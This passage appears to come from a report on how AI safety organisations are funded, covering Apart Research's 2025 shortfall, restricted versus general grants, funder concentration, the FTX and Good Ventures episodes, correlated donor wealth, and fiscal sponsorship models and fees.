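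Apart also said what it would do with smaller sums. With $238,700 it could continue its research and events for three months, and with $477,400 until the end of the year. With $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programmes.

The immediate cause of the crisis was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, which was itself short of money. Apart had been confident of renewal because it had exceeded the requirements of its last grant. Apart later said that the person investigating its application had rated it second among all their grants, and that the fund turned it down because of its size. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped, and slow replies from funders left little time to find an alternative. Apart was now seeking 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous twelve months.

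Apart said it had enough restricted money for specific research projects, from foundations and companies including Foresight, Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI. Money for the organisation as a whole and its core training programmes came mostly from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF had recommended $294,000 of general support in an earlier round. Without another grant like that, Apart could not be sure of keeping the staff who ran the organisation, even though it had money for research.

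Apart's funding shortage is good evidence that project grants don't replace general support. It is weaker evidence about indirect cost limits, because Apart did not blame them. The shortage was also partly due to what Apart worked on. Apart thought that organisations with a single technical agenda raised money more easily than one that mainly trained people, and a large restricted grant for the training programmes would have solved much of its problem.

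Apart was frank about what it could have done better:

- It should have kept track of which of its funders were themselves running short.
- It had expected funding to grow as AI became more capable and safety work more urgent.
- It had planned its growth from the rise in its own income between 2022 and 2024, which did not continue in 2025. Staying at its mid-2024 size for longer might have been wiser.
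- It should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts before they decided.
- It had told the AI safety community too little about its results, and had left personal stories out of its applications.
- It should have approached donors outside AI safety, though it expected this to take about two years to pay off.
- It had relied too much on past results to predict the next grant decision.

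It also admitted that it could have launched the appeal earlier. Several of these mistakes amount to hiring based on money that nobody had promised. More general support in 2024 might not have prevented that, and could have encouraged it.

The appeal began slowly, and an early count on Manifund showed $346 of the $10,000 minimum that Apart had to reach before it could receive any money there. Apart was also taking donations through its own website, so the Manifund count does not cover the whole campaign.

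Apart Research told a supporter that its co-founder, Esben Kran, had become chairman and was acting as interim chief executive while the board looked for a replacement. It said he was building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation, at the same time. Some donors may also have wanted to see who would be running Apart before they gave.

Apart Research survived at a smaller size, reporting about four full-time staff in November 2025, half the number in its request. It had run five more hackathons since June, including one under way that weekend with more than 1,000 participants. But it was turning away qualified applicants to its longer programmes, and it said it would have had two papers accepted at the main NeurIPS conference instead of one "but for capacity issues". It was seeking $90,000 to hire a research project manager and $80,000 for communications, two jobs that are difficult to fund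 from a research grant.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists a $200,000 project grant for Apart to run a six-month task force. The task force was to test how readily AI models manipulate people and give the EU AI Office usable measurements before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. At the spending rate in Apart's 2025 request, $200,000 would fund the whole organisation for two and a half months. Although Apart had become useful enough for a regulator's work to depend partly on it, the grant covered only this project.

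### The starvation cycle

Charities in other fields have had this problem for much longer. Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard gave it a name in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009), an essay in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. They described a loop:

1. Funders have unrealistic ideas of how little it costs to run a charity.
2. Charities feel pressure to match those ideas.
3. They spend too little on core operations, and report even less than they spend.
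4. Funders see the low figures, and expect the same or better next time.

Gregory and Howard worked at the Bridgespan Group, which advises charities and foundations. Bridgespan had examined four youth charities that reported overhead of 13% to 22%, and found that the real figures were 17% to 35%. Four charities are too few to say how large the gap usually is, but they show how an honest funder could underestimate overhead by relying on published accounts.

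Later studies cover more organisations. *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016), a Bridgespan study of 20 well-known nonprofits, found indirect costs between 21% and 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, commissioned a study of tax filings from more than 130,000 US nonprofits to find out what financially healthy ones spend on indirect costs. It used the result to set a rate of 29% in its *Indirect Cost Policy*.

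Universities have much higher rates. Azoulay, Gross and Sampat (2025) studied more than 350 institutions with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The institutions' negotiated rates averaged 58%, but NIH paid an average of 42%. Their analyses suggested that a proposed flat rate of 15% would significantly cut funding for many of these institutions.

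None of these samples consists of AI safety organisations, so they could overstate or understate the rate such a group needs. A medical school has laboratories to maintain, while an eight-person AI group needs only desks and rented computing. But the medical school can spread its finance department over hundreds of projects. The example organisation's 33% is between MacArthur's figure and Bridgespan's median, so it is not unusual among these figures. A 10% limit is well below all of them.

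The limit makes more sense for universities, where Coefficient applies it. A university has tuition fees and other funders to pay for its buildings. Researchers can also cite a published limit when the administration asks for more. An independent research group usually has no tuition fees, and its other funders may have the same limit.

AI safety organisations probably face less pressure to look cheap than Gregory and Howard's charities did. Some of their largest funders ask applicants to raise their budgets and salaries, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund labelled nearly all of its listed 2025 grants as general support. However, two of these general support grants went to named teams within Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026. The teams could spend the money freely, but it was restricted for the organisation as a whole. In its fundraising,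 Rethink Priorities said unrestricted money was the most valuable kind because it helps the entire organisation run efficiently and react quickly to neglected or urgent opportunities.

Some funders outside AI safety also set no fixed limit on indirect costs. The Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits’ work* sets no maximum or minimum rate for US nonprofits. The foundation accepts the rate in the proposal or discusses it with the applicant. This is harder to administer than a flat 10%, but it gives charities no reason to hide their costs.

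### What happens after a large unrestricted gift

Seeing what happens to organisations that suddenly get a lot of unrestricted money is a better test of such funding than asking recipients whether they like it. The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given billions of dollars to charities since 2020, mostly without restrictions. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which researches foundations, followed several hundred of the recipients over three years with surveys and interviews.

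The median gift was about $5 million, far larger than a typical foundation grant. Most recipients said the money had strengthened their finances and let them do more. Most leaders did not report the "financial cliff" that critics had worried about, in which charities would use a one-off gift to hire staff they could not pay later. The center published these findings in *Giving Big* (2022), *Emerging Impacts* (2023) and *Breaking the Mold* (2025).

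The results are encouraging, but they can't show how much of the benefit came from the lack of restrictions. Scott's team chose organisations that already looked well run, and the evidence comes largely from people who had good reason to be grateful. The gifts were also very large. At the example organisation, $5 million would pay for everything for more than four years, and even a restricted grant of that size would help. To separate the effect of the money from the effect of the terms, a study would have to compare similar organisations that received the same amount on different terms.

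For a small AI safety group, the more relevant comparison is between the same $300,000 grant with and without restrictions. If funder B removed its restrictions, the example organisation could put $75,000 of the grant towards core operations instead of $27,000. The extra $48,000 would pay for about two months of core operations, which is useful but much less dramatic than the stories about Scott's gifts.

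### The case for restrictions

Funders have good reasons to restrict grants, most obviously accountability, especially for public money. ARIA says that its first duty is to the taxpayer, and that every expense must be necessary for the project, good value and openly justified. Its rules even limit alcohol at funded events to two drinks per person. Most small charities would dislike the paperwork, but a government agency that gave £1 million for "anything within your mission" would struggle to explain to a parliamentary committee what it had bought.

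Restrictions also make proposals easier to compare. A funder choosing between ten interpretability projects can ask what each will produce, who will do it and what it will cost. To compare ten whole organisations, the funder would have to judge their managers, their other projects and their future plans. A flat overhead rate saves time too. UK AISI tells applicants that it can process a successful application much faster if they choose the standard 20% rate. Faster processing also benefits applicants, since the field has so few grantmakers.

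Restrictions also protect donors against drift. A donor who pays for research on detecting deception in AI models may not want the organisation to move into policy advice a year later. Schmidt Sciences splits multi-year projects into one-year gifts and decides whether to fund each new year based on progress towards the goals in the proposal. It can therefore stop funding a project after any year, but the recipient of a three-year award is assured of only one year's funding at a time, unless it can show that the law or university rules require more up front.

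A restriction can even protect the researchers. If the example organisation lost funder A, its director would be tempted to pay the rent with funder B's money, but the restriction reserves that money for the people working on B's project. This doesn't help them much if the organisation can no longer run a payroll, but it can stop the loss of one funder from using up the money for everything else.

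Some restricted grants would not have been made as general support. Founders Pledge wanted manipulation tests ready before an August deadline, and may have had little interest in paying Apart's rent. A funder can also like one project at an organisation whose management it doubts. An organisation that insists on general support in such cases could get nothing.

These are all reasons to restrict what a grant is for, but none requires the funder to pay less than the project costs. Restricted grants often do pay less, however. Under its *Policy on indirect costs*, Giving What We Can, a charity that runs a donation platform, limits indirect costs to 10% when it funds a particular project, and treats grants for an organisation's entire operations separately. But a funder can name the project, demand receipts and still accept a calculated rate, as UK AISI and ARIA do.

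If funder B paid the full 33%, its $300,000 would buy $225,000 of research instead of $273,000, about a sixth less. B would be paying for management that funder A had been covering, and would have to explain to its own donors why the same grant now paid for fewer researchers.

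## Dependence on a few funders

If funder B left, the example organisation's income would fall by $25,000 a month, and its $300,000 reserve would cover the gap for twelve months while it adjusted. If funder A left, the gap would be $50,000 a month and the reserve would last six months. Each is one of three payers, so the number of payers is a poor measure of the organisation's risk.

### How to measure it

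Funding concentration is how far an organisation's income depends on a few payers. The usual measure squares each payer's share of income and adds up the results. For the example organisation, this gives:

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375

An organisation with a single payer scores 1, and one with thousands of small donors scores close to 0. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal payers that would produce it, which is 2.7 here. Economists call this score the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

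The score rises to 0.625 if A and B count as a single kind of income (grants) and the contract as another. It is 0.51 if one counts only the money that pays for core operations, of which A provides 66%, the contract 25% and B 9%. The core-operations score is the most useful one for a director worried about paying the rent.

The same calculation for the whole field, using the totals in Manifund's bulletin, gives a score of 0.54 for 2025 and about 0.33 for 2026. That is like going from fewer than two equal funders to three. The new money seems to have made the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, although the 2026 totals include targets and ceilings. But most of the larger new funders choose whom to approach, so a small organisation's own income may be as concentrated as before.

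### Research on other nonprofits

Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang introduced this measure to research on charities in 1991. They called a charity vulnerable if a financial shock, such as the loss of a large donor, would probably make it cut services immediately. They proposed four warning signs, which 990 Finder's *Tuckman-Chang Vulnerability Assessment* still calculates from American charities' tax filings. The table applies these signs to the example organisation, assuming that the reserve is its only asset.

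| Indicator | Warning sign | Example organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets as a share of yearly spending | Low | 25% |
| Income concentration | High | 0.375 |
| Management costs as a share of spending | Low | 25% |
| Surplus as a share of income | Low | 0% |

Tuckman and Chang considered low management costs a warning sign, reasoning that a charity with very little management has nothing to cut in a crisis except its programmes. A funder that limits indirect costs to 10% pushes its grantees towards that risk.

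Researchers disagree about how well the four signs work. *Nonprofit Financial Vulnerability* compared several models and found that Tuckman and Chang's predicted better than the others, and that a reduced version of it did better still. An earlier comparison with two corporate bankruptcy models ranked one of the bankruptcy models higher, and found that none of the models predicted distress well.

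The evidence on diversification is also mixed. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 258 estimates from 40 studies, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager found that charities with more diverse income were in slightly better financial health on average. Some studies found the opposite. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, for example, followed 11,335 organisations from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification made their finances worse.

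Diversification may also help less during a recession, when charities most need it. Choi studied charities' income from 2004 to 2012 and found that those with more diverse sources had steadier income in normal years, but the benefit shrank during the Great Recession of 2008. A recession hits donors, governments and customers together, so having all three protects a charity less.

These studies are only a rough guide for an AI safety group because they mostly count kinds of income, such as donations, government grants and sales. A charity that gets all its donations from one donor can score the same as one with 10,000 donors. The small average effect is good evidence against telling every charity to find a new kind of income, but much weaker evidence about whether an organisation should rely on one foundation or four.

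In *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, published in Nonprofit Quarterly, Hager and Hung set out the practical arguments on both sides. More sources give a charity options when one ends, some independence from each funder, and more people who know its work. But every source takes staff time, and a new one may cost more than it brings in at first. Contracts often have the highest administrative costs. Donors may also give less if they see that somebody else is already giving, which economists call crowding out. A small donor who sees a large Coefficient grant on an organisation's website could easily conclude that the organisation doesn't need another $5,000.

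Suppose the example organisation replaced funder A with six funders that each gave $100,000. Its concentration would fall from 0.375 to 0.17. If each payer has an independent 80% chance of renewing, the expected loss is $240,000 a year either way, but the pattern of losses is very different:

| | Three payers | Eight payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone renews | 51% | 17% |
| Chance of losing half the income or more | 23% | 7% |

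The organisation would lose a funder in five years out of six, but would seldom lose enough money to threaten its existence. If each funder requires three weeks of calls, applications and reports a year, six funders require 18 weeks, compared with three for a single funder. If a manager costing $120,000 a year does this work, the extra 15 weeks cost about $35,000. That seems a fair price for cutting the risk of a disaster by two-thirds, provided that six such funders exist and that they decide independently, which is the harder condition to meet.

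### The collapse of FTX in 2022

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year. By the end of June it had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments in AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other work on the long-term future. On 10 November its whole team resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

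Grantees with signed agreements lost any money that had not yet been paid, and others had planned their next year around a renewal. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because an American bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover gifts that the company made in the two years before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, decided to return its $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million, faced a court request for its records a year later. The collapse also hurt organisations that had received no FTX money themselves but belonged to a larger charity that had.

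Runway calculations usually leave out the risk of having to return a grant. If funder A's $600,000 had come from FTX and the example organisation had already spent it, the FTX bankruptcy estate could have demanded the full amount back, which is twice the organisation's reserve. A careful director would have stopped treating the reserve as money to spend even before any demand arrived.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place to seek replacement funding, and within days it invited affected grantees to apply. But it also paused most of its new commitments in the same fields while it decided how strict its funding criteria should be. Its main donors had also become poorer, because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Organisations that had lost FTX's support were now competing with more applicants for less money. Although FTX and Open Philanthropy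 were separate funders, both became less reliable in the same month.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, decided to stop funding certain kinds of work, though it had not run out of money. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended most of its grants, and from the middle of that year they could no longer count on it to fund projects in these areas, however good the project. The areas included the "rationality community" (people interested in improving human reasoning, many of whom were early supporters of AI safety), research on whether AI systems could have experiences, and the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Good Ventures also would not fund some right-of-centre work on AI policy, but mainstream technical safety research remained eligible.

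Lightcone Infrastructure was the best-known organisation to lose funding, and it had already lost another funder, FTX. It runs LessWrong, a website where researchers publish and debate much of the work on AI alignment, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Lighthaven roughly pays for itself by renting out space, but LessWrong and most of Lightcone's other projects bring in little money.

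Lightcone asked its readers for $3 million in late 2024 and, a year later, for about $2 million in habryka's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*. In the second appeal, habryka argued that gifts to Lightcone were unusually valuable because most large funders were unable to support it. This argument was more convincing than it usually is from fundraisers, who have an obvious reason to make it. When a donor leaves a whole area, that is much weaker evidence that the donor saw a problem with any one organisation in it than a normal rejection would be.

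Few small research groups could copy this rescue. Lightcone owned a website that thousands of potential donors, some of them wealthy, read every week. An eight-person group that publishes technical papers has no comparable website and would probably have to find one or two large donors instead.

Open Philanthropy later reported that Good Ventures had partly relaxed its withdrawal and would again consider right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, case by case. In 2026 Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding, launched a funding platform called Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz was among the funders who joined its first round. These changes came too late to help with payroll in 2024.

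Growth in total funding doesn't protect an organisation from a change in one donor's interests, unless some of the new money comes from people with different interests. Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have agreed. They were already advising more than 20 other donors, and one staff member hoped that AI safety would eventually have several funders as large as Good Ventures.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

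The Long-Term Future Fund declined slowly. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to. The average grant was a little over $40,000, and many recipients were individuals or new projects with no other funder.

The fund also distributed money from Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 offered to add two dollars for every dollar that other people donated to the fund, up to $3.5 million. A grantee supported by both had to apply to each, maintain a relationship with each and satisfy the opinions of each, but some of the money came from the same source.

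Lack of money partly explains why the fund's grants fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. The fund was short of money in the middle of that year, when it turned down Apart Research. But a shortage can't fully explain why it closed in August 2026. It planned to give about a quarter of its remaining balance to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which reported a seed grant of about $1 million. If that grant was the quarter, the old fund had around $4 million before making it, more than three times what it gave in 2025.

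Its managers had other reasons to stop. They worked on the fund part-time and believed that their other projects did more good. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals, companies or groups working close to politics, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that ran the fund. They also saw other funders making the kind of small grants that had once been rare. A funder can therefore close while it still has money and its field is growing, because the few people who run it prefer other work.

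This ending was much more orderly than FTX's. The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the balance themselves, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons also took over most of the open applications. It has a full-time team and accepts applications at any time, though EA Funds warned that replies would be slow in the first few months.

The replacement fund suits new projects better than established ones. A grant of $150,000, the top of its usual range, would cover the example organisation's costs for six weeks. The fund leaves established organisations to larger institutional funders, which it believes already serve them well, though this may not be true of the example organisation.

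### Does one refusal cause others?

Organisations often fear that if Coefficient Giving turns them down, every other funder will too. The best-documented dispute concerns the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws. In May 2025 it had ten staff, a $1.6 million annual budget and about $150,000 in the bank. That month its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for money and named eight funders and donors that had declined to help, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund. The centre stopped operating within weeks.

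In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding and hiring a new employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising a year's pay for that person took about one hour. In 2025 the centre's income suddenly fell by more than half. Funders said that other opportunities looked better, that politics no longer seemed a promising route, or that they had heard from third parties that the centre was not a good use of money. None offered a specific criticism that Green-Lowe could answer.

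Three processes could produce a row of refusals like this:

- **Imitation.** A funder says no because another funder did.
- **Independent agreement.** Each funder investigates and finds the same weaknesses.
- **Shared information.** Each funder makes its own decision, but they all telephone the same few people for an opinion.

Eight refusals are much stronger evidence that an organisation is weak if the funders decided independently than if seven of them copied the first. Suppose a funder turns down a strong organisation 60% of the time, because money is limited, and a weak one 95% of the time. Eight independent funders would all refuse a strong organisation in about 1.7% of cases and a weak one in 66%. A potential donor who began by thinking the organisation equally likely to be strong or weak should now be almost 98% sure that it is weak. If seven of the funders copied the first, the eight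 refusals count as only one, and the donor should be only 61% sure.

There is some evidence that the funders judged the centre independently. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected it in March 2024, in a year when other donors were still giving generously, so one refusal clearly did not settle the matter for everyone. Open Philanthropy gave its own reasons for rejecting the centre. It thought well of the centre's policy drafting but doubted its political skill, and it had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organisations such as the centre. These may lobby much more freely than charities, but their donors can't deduct their gifts. Longview told the centre that it had investigated several other groups and found better opportunities, more than its donors could afford to fund.

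The centre also had weaknesses that several funders could have noticed independently. A former employee at first mainly blamed funders' reluctance to support advocacy, but later gave more weight to the centre's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early. Green-Lowe accepted that a co-founder's departure counted against the centre, but thought funders had given the departure far too much weight.

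Other evidence is also consistent with funders relying on shared information. One of SFF's evaluators admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said, and Macroscopic had asked its advisers. If Hazell is right that only a few dozen people in the world do AI safety grantmaking, they probably know many of the same experts and ask them about the same applicants. This saves everyone time when the experts are right, but when they are wrong, every funder makes the same mistake and the applicant never hears what it was.

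Direct imitation is harder to show in this case, because nobody has produced a message in which a funder said it declined a grant because Open Philanthropy had. Such messages would be rare even if imitation were common, so their absence is only weak evidence against imitation.

Individual donors had to decide without knowing any of this. One commenter on the appeal argued that people should be wary of an organisation that every major funder has passed over, because funders often have private information and good reasons not to publish it. Another donor had the same worry but gave $10,000 after a night's thought. The commenter's caution is sensible for donors who can't investigate themselves. But if all smaller donors followed it, they would support only what the large funders already liked and add nothing to the diversity of funding.

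A second case, Arkose, worked on research talent and had nothing to do with lobbying. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning researchers to interest them in AI safety. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones, mostly without useful feedback, though several funders told it that it fell just short of their bar. Arkose appealed for $200,000, which with its remaining money would have funded another year, but it closed.

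Near misses from several funders suggest that each judged Arkose by its own standard, but that the standards were similar. If four funders had each had an independent 40% chance of saying yes, all four would have refused only 13% of the time. Arkose may have been unlucky, or it may have had closer to one or two independent chances than four.

Funders did have reasons to hesitate besides copying one another. Only 52% of the researchers Arkose spoke to filled in a survey after their call. Of those, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which is about 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. The others either didn't report this effect or didn't respond. Arkose guessed that funders might also have worried that a poor first conversation would put senior researchers off the subject.

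Both cases are also a biased sample, because organisations that lose one large funder and find another don't publish farewell posts. Some organisations can survive a refusal from the largest funder. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, has raised money from SFF and the Future of Life Institute without Open Philanthropy's support. SFF had also funded the Center for AI Policy.

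The two cases are more consistent with funders sharing information and applying similar standards than with funders copying a leader. An applicant who approaches eight funders should still expect fewer than eight independent chances. But if the problem is what two or three referees are saying, a director can sometimes find out who they are and talk to them. That would not influence a funder that is waiting to see what Coefficient does.

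### Different funders, the same source of wealth

Funders with very different views can still run short of money at the same time if their wealth is in the same industry. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of Coefficient's and SFF's giving respectively, were both early investors in the AI company Anthropic. Moskovitz also owns shares in Meta, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI.

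The next wave of donors will probably depend on AI companies even more. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, TNW reported in September 2026. EA Funds cites another estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion.

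These figures cover every charitable cause. If 1% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient's recorded giving in 2025. Berger's projection also depended on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. A small organisation can't treat a pledge of shares as runway, because employees of an unlisted company can sell their shares only when the company or its investors arrange a sale, and they usually have to wait several months after a listing.

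A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let σ be the typical swing in one funder's yearly giving, as a fraction of its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two funders, which is 0 if they move independently and 1 if they always move together. With three equal funders, the typical swing in total income is:

σ√((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

At a correlation of 0, this is 0.58σ, so having three funders instead of one reduces the variability by over 40%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.93σ, a reduction of only about 7%.

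For unequal funders, the formula uses the concentration score, C:

σ√(C + ρ(1 − C))

| Payers | Concentration | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| Example organisation's three | 0.375 | 0.61σ | 0.79σ | 0.94σ |
| Eight, with funder A split into six | 0.17 | 0.41σ | 0.71σ | 0.91σ |

If σ is 30% and the payers are independent, the example organisation's income would typically vary by about $220,000 a year, which its $300,000 reserve could absorb. At a correlation of 0.8, the variation would be about $337,000, more than the reserve. Splitting funder A into six would reduce that only to about $329,000 and would still take the extra 15 weeks of staff time.

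Finding one payer with an unrelated source of money would help more. If A and B both depend on AI shares but the contract is with a government whose budget doesn't, the typical swing falls from 0.94σ to 0.76σ (about $273,000). This assumes that the government is no less reliable than the other two. Budget cuts and elections can disrupt government funding, but an AI company's poor results seldom cause them.

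Nobody has measured the correlation between AI safety funders, so 0.8 is only an illustration. The real correlation is probably lower from one year to the next, because foundations can spend from savings when share prices fall and normally honour grants they have already promised. A fall mostly threatens new grants and renewals, so an organisation in the first year of a three-year grant has time to react, unlike one whose grant ends next month.

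Shares in technology companies can fall quickly. The PHLX index of chip makers lost more than a third of its value in 2022. The index is an imperfect guide to the wealth of Moskovitz, Tallinn or Anthropic's employees. But if Coefficient's donors lost a quarter of their wealth and cut their giving in proportion, its expected $1 billion for 2026 would fall by $250 million. The six funders that take general applications expect to give a total of $142 million, so they could not fill the gap even if they funded nothing else.

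Austin Chen of Manifund has asked how a crash in AI shares would affect the field. A common reply is that safety funding may matter less after such a crash. If shares crash because AI is less capable or improving more slowly than investors expected, the dangers are further away and researchers have more time. By the same reasoning, donors who worry about AI should be happy to own AI shares, since they will be richest when the problem is most urgent.

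The reply makes sense for a donor planning over decades, but it is less reassuring for an organisation with eight salaries to pay. Teams that break up in a slow year don't reassemble when progress speeds up again, and by then the researchers may be working for AI companies.

Share prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities. Interest rates may rise, investors may decide that data centres cost too much, or competition may eliminate profits while the models keep improving. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but internet use kept growing every year. AI safety has already lost a funder at a bad time. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

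## Fiscal sponsorship: legal structure, fees and control

The example organisation's three payers all send their money to one bank account, which belongs to its fiscal sponsor. The sponsor keeps 7% and has the final say over how the organisation spends the rest. The organisation's eight researchers accept this because many funders could not otherwise pay them.

### Why a new project needs a host

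Gregory Colvin's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (1993) sets out six legal ways for a charity to support a project that lacks charitable status, and American sponsors still identify them by the letters Colvin gave them. Sponsorship usually starts with a donor who, "by law or preference", funds only 501(c)(3) organisations.

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, may give to recipients other than charities, but they must then monitor the spending themselves and risk substantial penalties for mistakes. Most therefore don't, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Do you really know what ‘fiscal sponsorship’ is?* Donor-advised funds are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Manifund says most of them support only established charities, so these donors can't easily use them to pay an independent researcher who has no sponsor.

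The alternative is to set up a charity. Granted AI's *Fiscal Sponsorship Guide for Projects* estimates that 501(c)(3) status takes six to ten months to obtain and costs $600 or more in IRS fees, excluding legal and state registration costs. Granted AI sells help with grant applications, so its figures are only a rough guide. A group that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can use a shorter application form, but the example organisation is 24 times that size.

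A sponsor must have full discretion and control over the money, or the arrangement would not be legal. If a donor gives to a charity on condition that the charity hands the money to a particular group, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats the gift as going straight to that group, and the donor loses the tax deduction if the group isn't a charity. Colvin objected to the older name "fiscal agent" because an agent takes orders from a client, and here the charity has to be in charge. Some projects still think of their sponsor as a bookkeeping service with a tax number.

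### From the donor to the payroll

The two common forms are Model A, in which the project is legally part of the sponsor, and Model C, in which the project is a separate body that receives grants from the sponsor. Under Model A, funder B's $300,000 would reach the example organisation's researchers like this:

1. The director writes the application on the sponsor's behalf. The sponsor signs the grant agreement, because the project has no legal existence of its own.
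2. B pays the sponsor, which records the money in a restricted fund for the project and moves $21,000 of it to its own general fund.
3. The director plans how to spend the other $279,000, within B's terms and the sponsor's policies.
4. The sponsor runs the payroll, since the eight researchers are its employees, and pays suppliers directly.
5. The sponsor reports to B and covers the project in its own tax return.

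Model C involves two grants, one from the funder to the sponsor and one from the sponsor to the project. The sponsor's board first approves the project as serving the sponsor's own charitable purposes, and the sponsor and project sign a grant agreement, ideally before anyone approaches a funder. The project runs its own payroll, files its own tax returns and reports its spending to the sponsor. Some sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). A project with such a sponsor needs its own cash to begin work.

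| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Employs the staff | Sponsor | Project |
| Signs contracts | Sponsor | Project, though the sponsor signs with the original funder |
| Bears liability | Sponsor | Project; the sponsor answers for choosing and monitoring it |
| Owns research output | Sponsor, unless the agreement differs | Normally the project |
| Can end the arrangement | Either side, on the agreement's terms, but the sponsor must approve the project's next home | Either side, on the agreement's terms; the sponsor can withhold money if it has good reason to expect misuse |
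| Usual fee | 10–15% | 4–9% |

The fees in the table are the usual ranges across all American charities, as given by Northeastern University School of Law.

Research groups probably give the ownership row too little attention. Under Model A, the sponsor by default owns the code, datasets and copyrights that the staff produce, as well as the project's name if it is a trademark. Superbloom (2026), a sponsor of technology projects, tells applicants this and allows exceptions by written agreement. A director who hasn't read the sponsorship agreement may discover the rule only when the group wants to license a tool or leave the sponsor.

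Model A protects the people running the project from personal liability. If the example organisation couldn't pay a computing bill, the supplier would ordinarily sue only the sponsor. But Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* notes that a sponsor may charge a settlement, and the staff time spent on it, to the fund of the project that caused the problem, so the researchers could still lose grant money.

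Under Model C, a sponsor usually can't pass on general support, the kind of money small organisations most need, because the project isn't bound by the rules for charities and could spend the money on something that isn't charitable (Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship*). If Funder A gave $600,000 for anything within the example organisation's mission, the organisation would still receive it as a grant for specified charitable work. That work could include rent and management, but only if the sponsor agreed. Under Model A, the sponsor can spend the same $600,000 on any of the project's charitable costs.

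A sponsor's control has limits in both models. Although federal tax law emphasises the sponsor's discretion, state charitable trust law emphasises what the sponsor and project promised donors. If they raised money for research on AI deception, the sponsor generally can't simply decide to spend it on a different project. Colvin thinks a Model C project that has kept to its agreement should also be able to enforce it as a contract.

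### Hosts for AI safety projects

Several hosts specialise in AI safety or take many projects from the field. The table applies their fees to funder B's $300,000 grant.

| Host | Fee | Fee on $300,000 | Open to new projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | $15,000–$30,000 | Invites enquiries |
| SparkWell (Anti Entropy) | 7% of money raised or received | $21,000 | On a 2026 list of hosts |
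| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $21,000 | Yes, with limited places |
| Manifund | 5%, requested from large donors | $15,000 | Anyone can post a proposal |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | $42,000 or more | Takes expressions of interest |

Ashgro's *FAQs* describe a Model A sponsor for projects too small or too temporary to run their own charity, such as a lone researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group. Ashgro handles accounting, legal compliance and tax, and gives project leads a website that shows how much money is left.

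SparkWell sponsors projects for six, 12 or 24 months, with the aim that each becomes an independent organisation. Its fee includes monthly check-ins and advice on becoming independent. Convergence Analysis, which also does its own research on AI governance, promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, it asks projects for yearly spending of at least $100,000 and "strong funding prospects". Manifund is closer to Model C, since it signs grant agreements with individuals and small groups and sends them the money.

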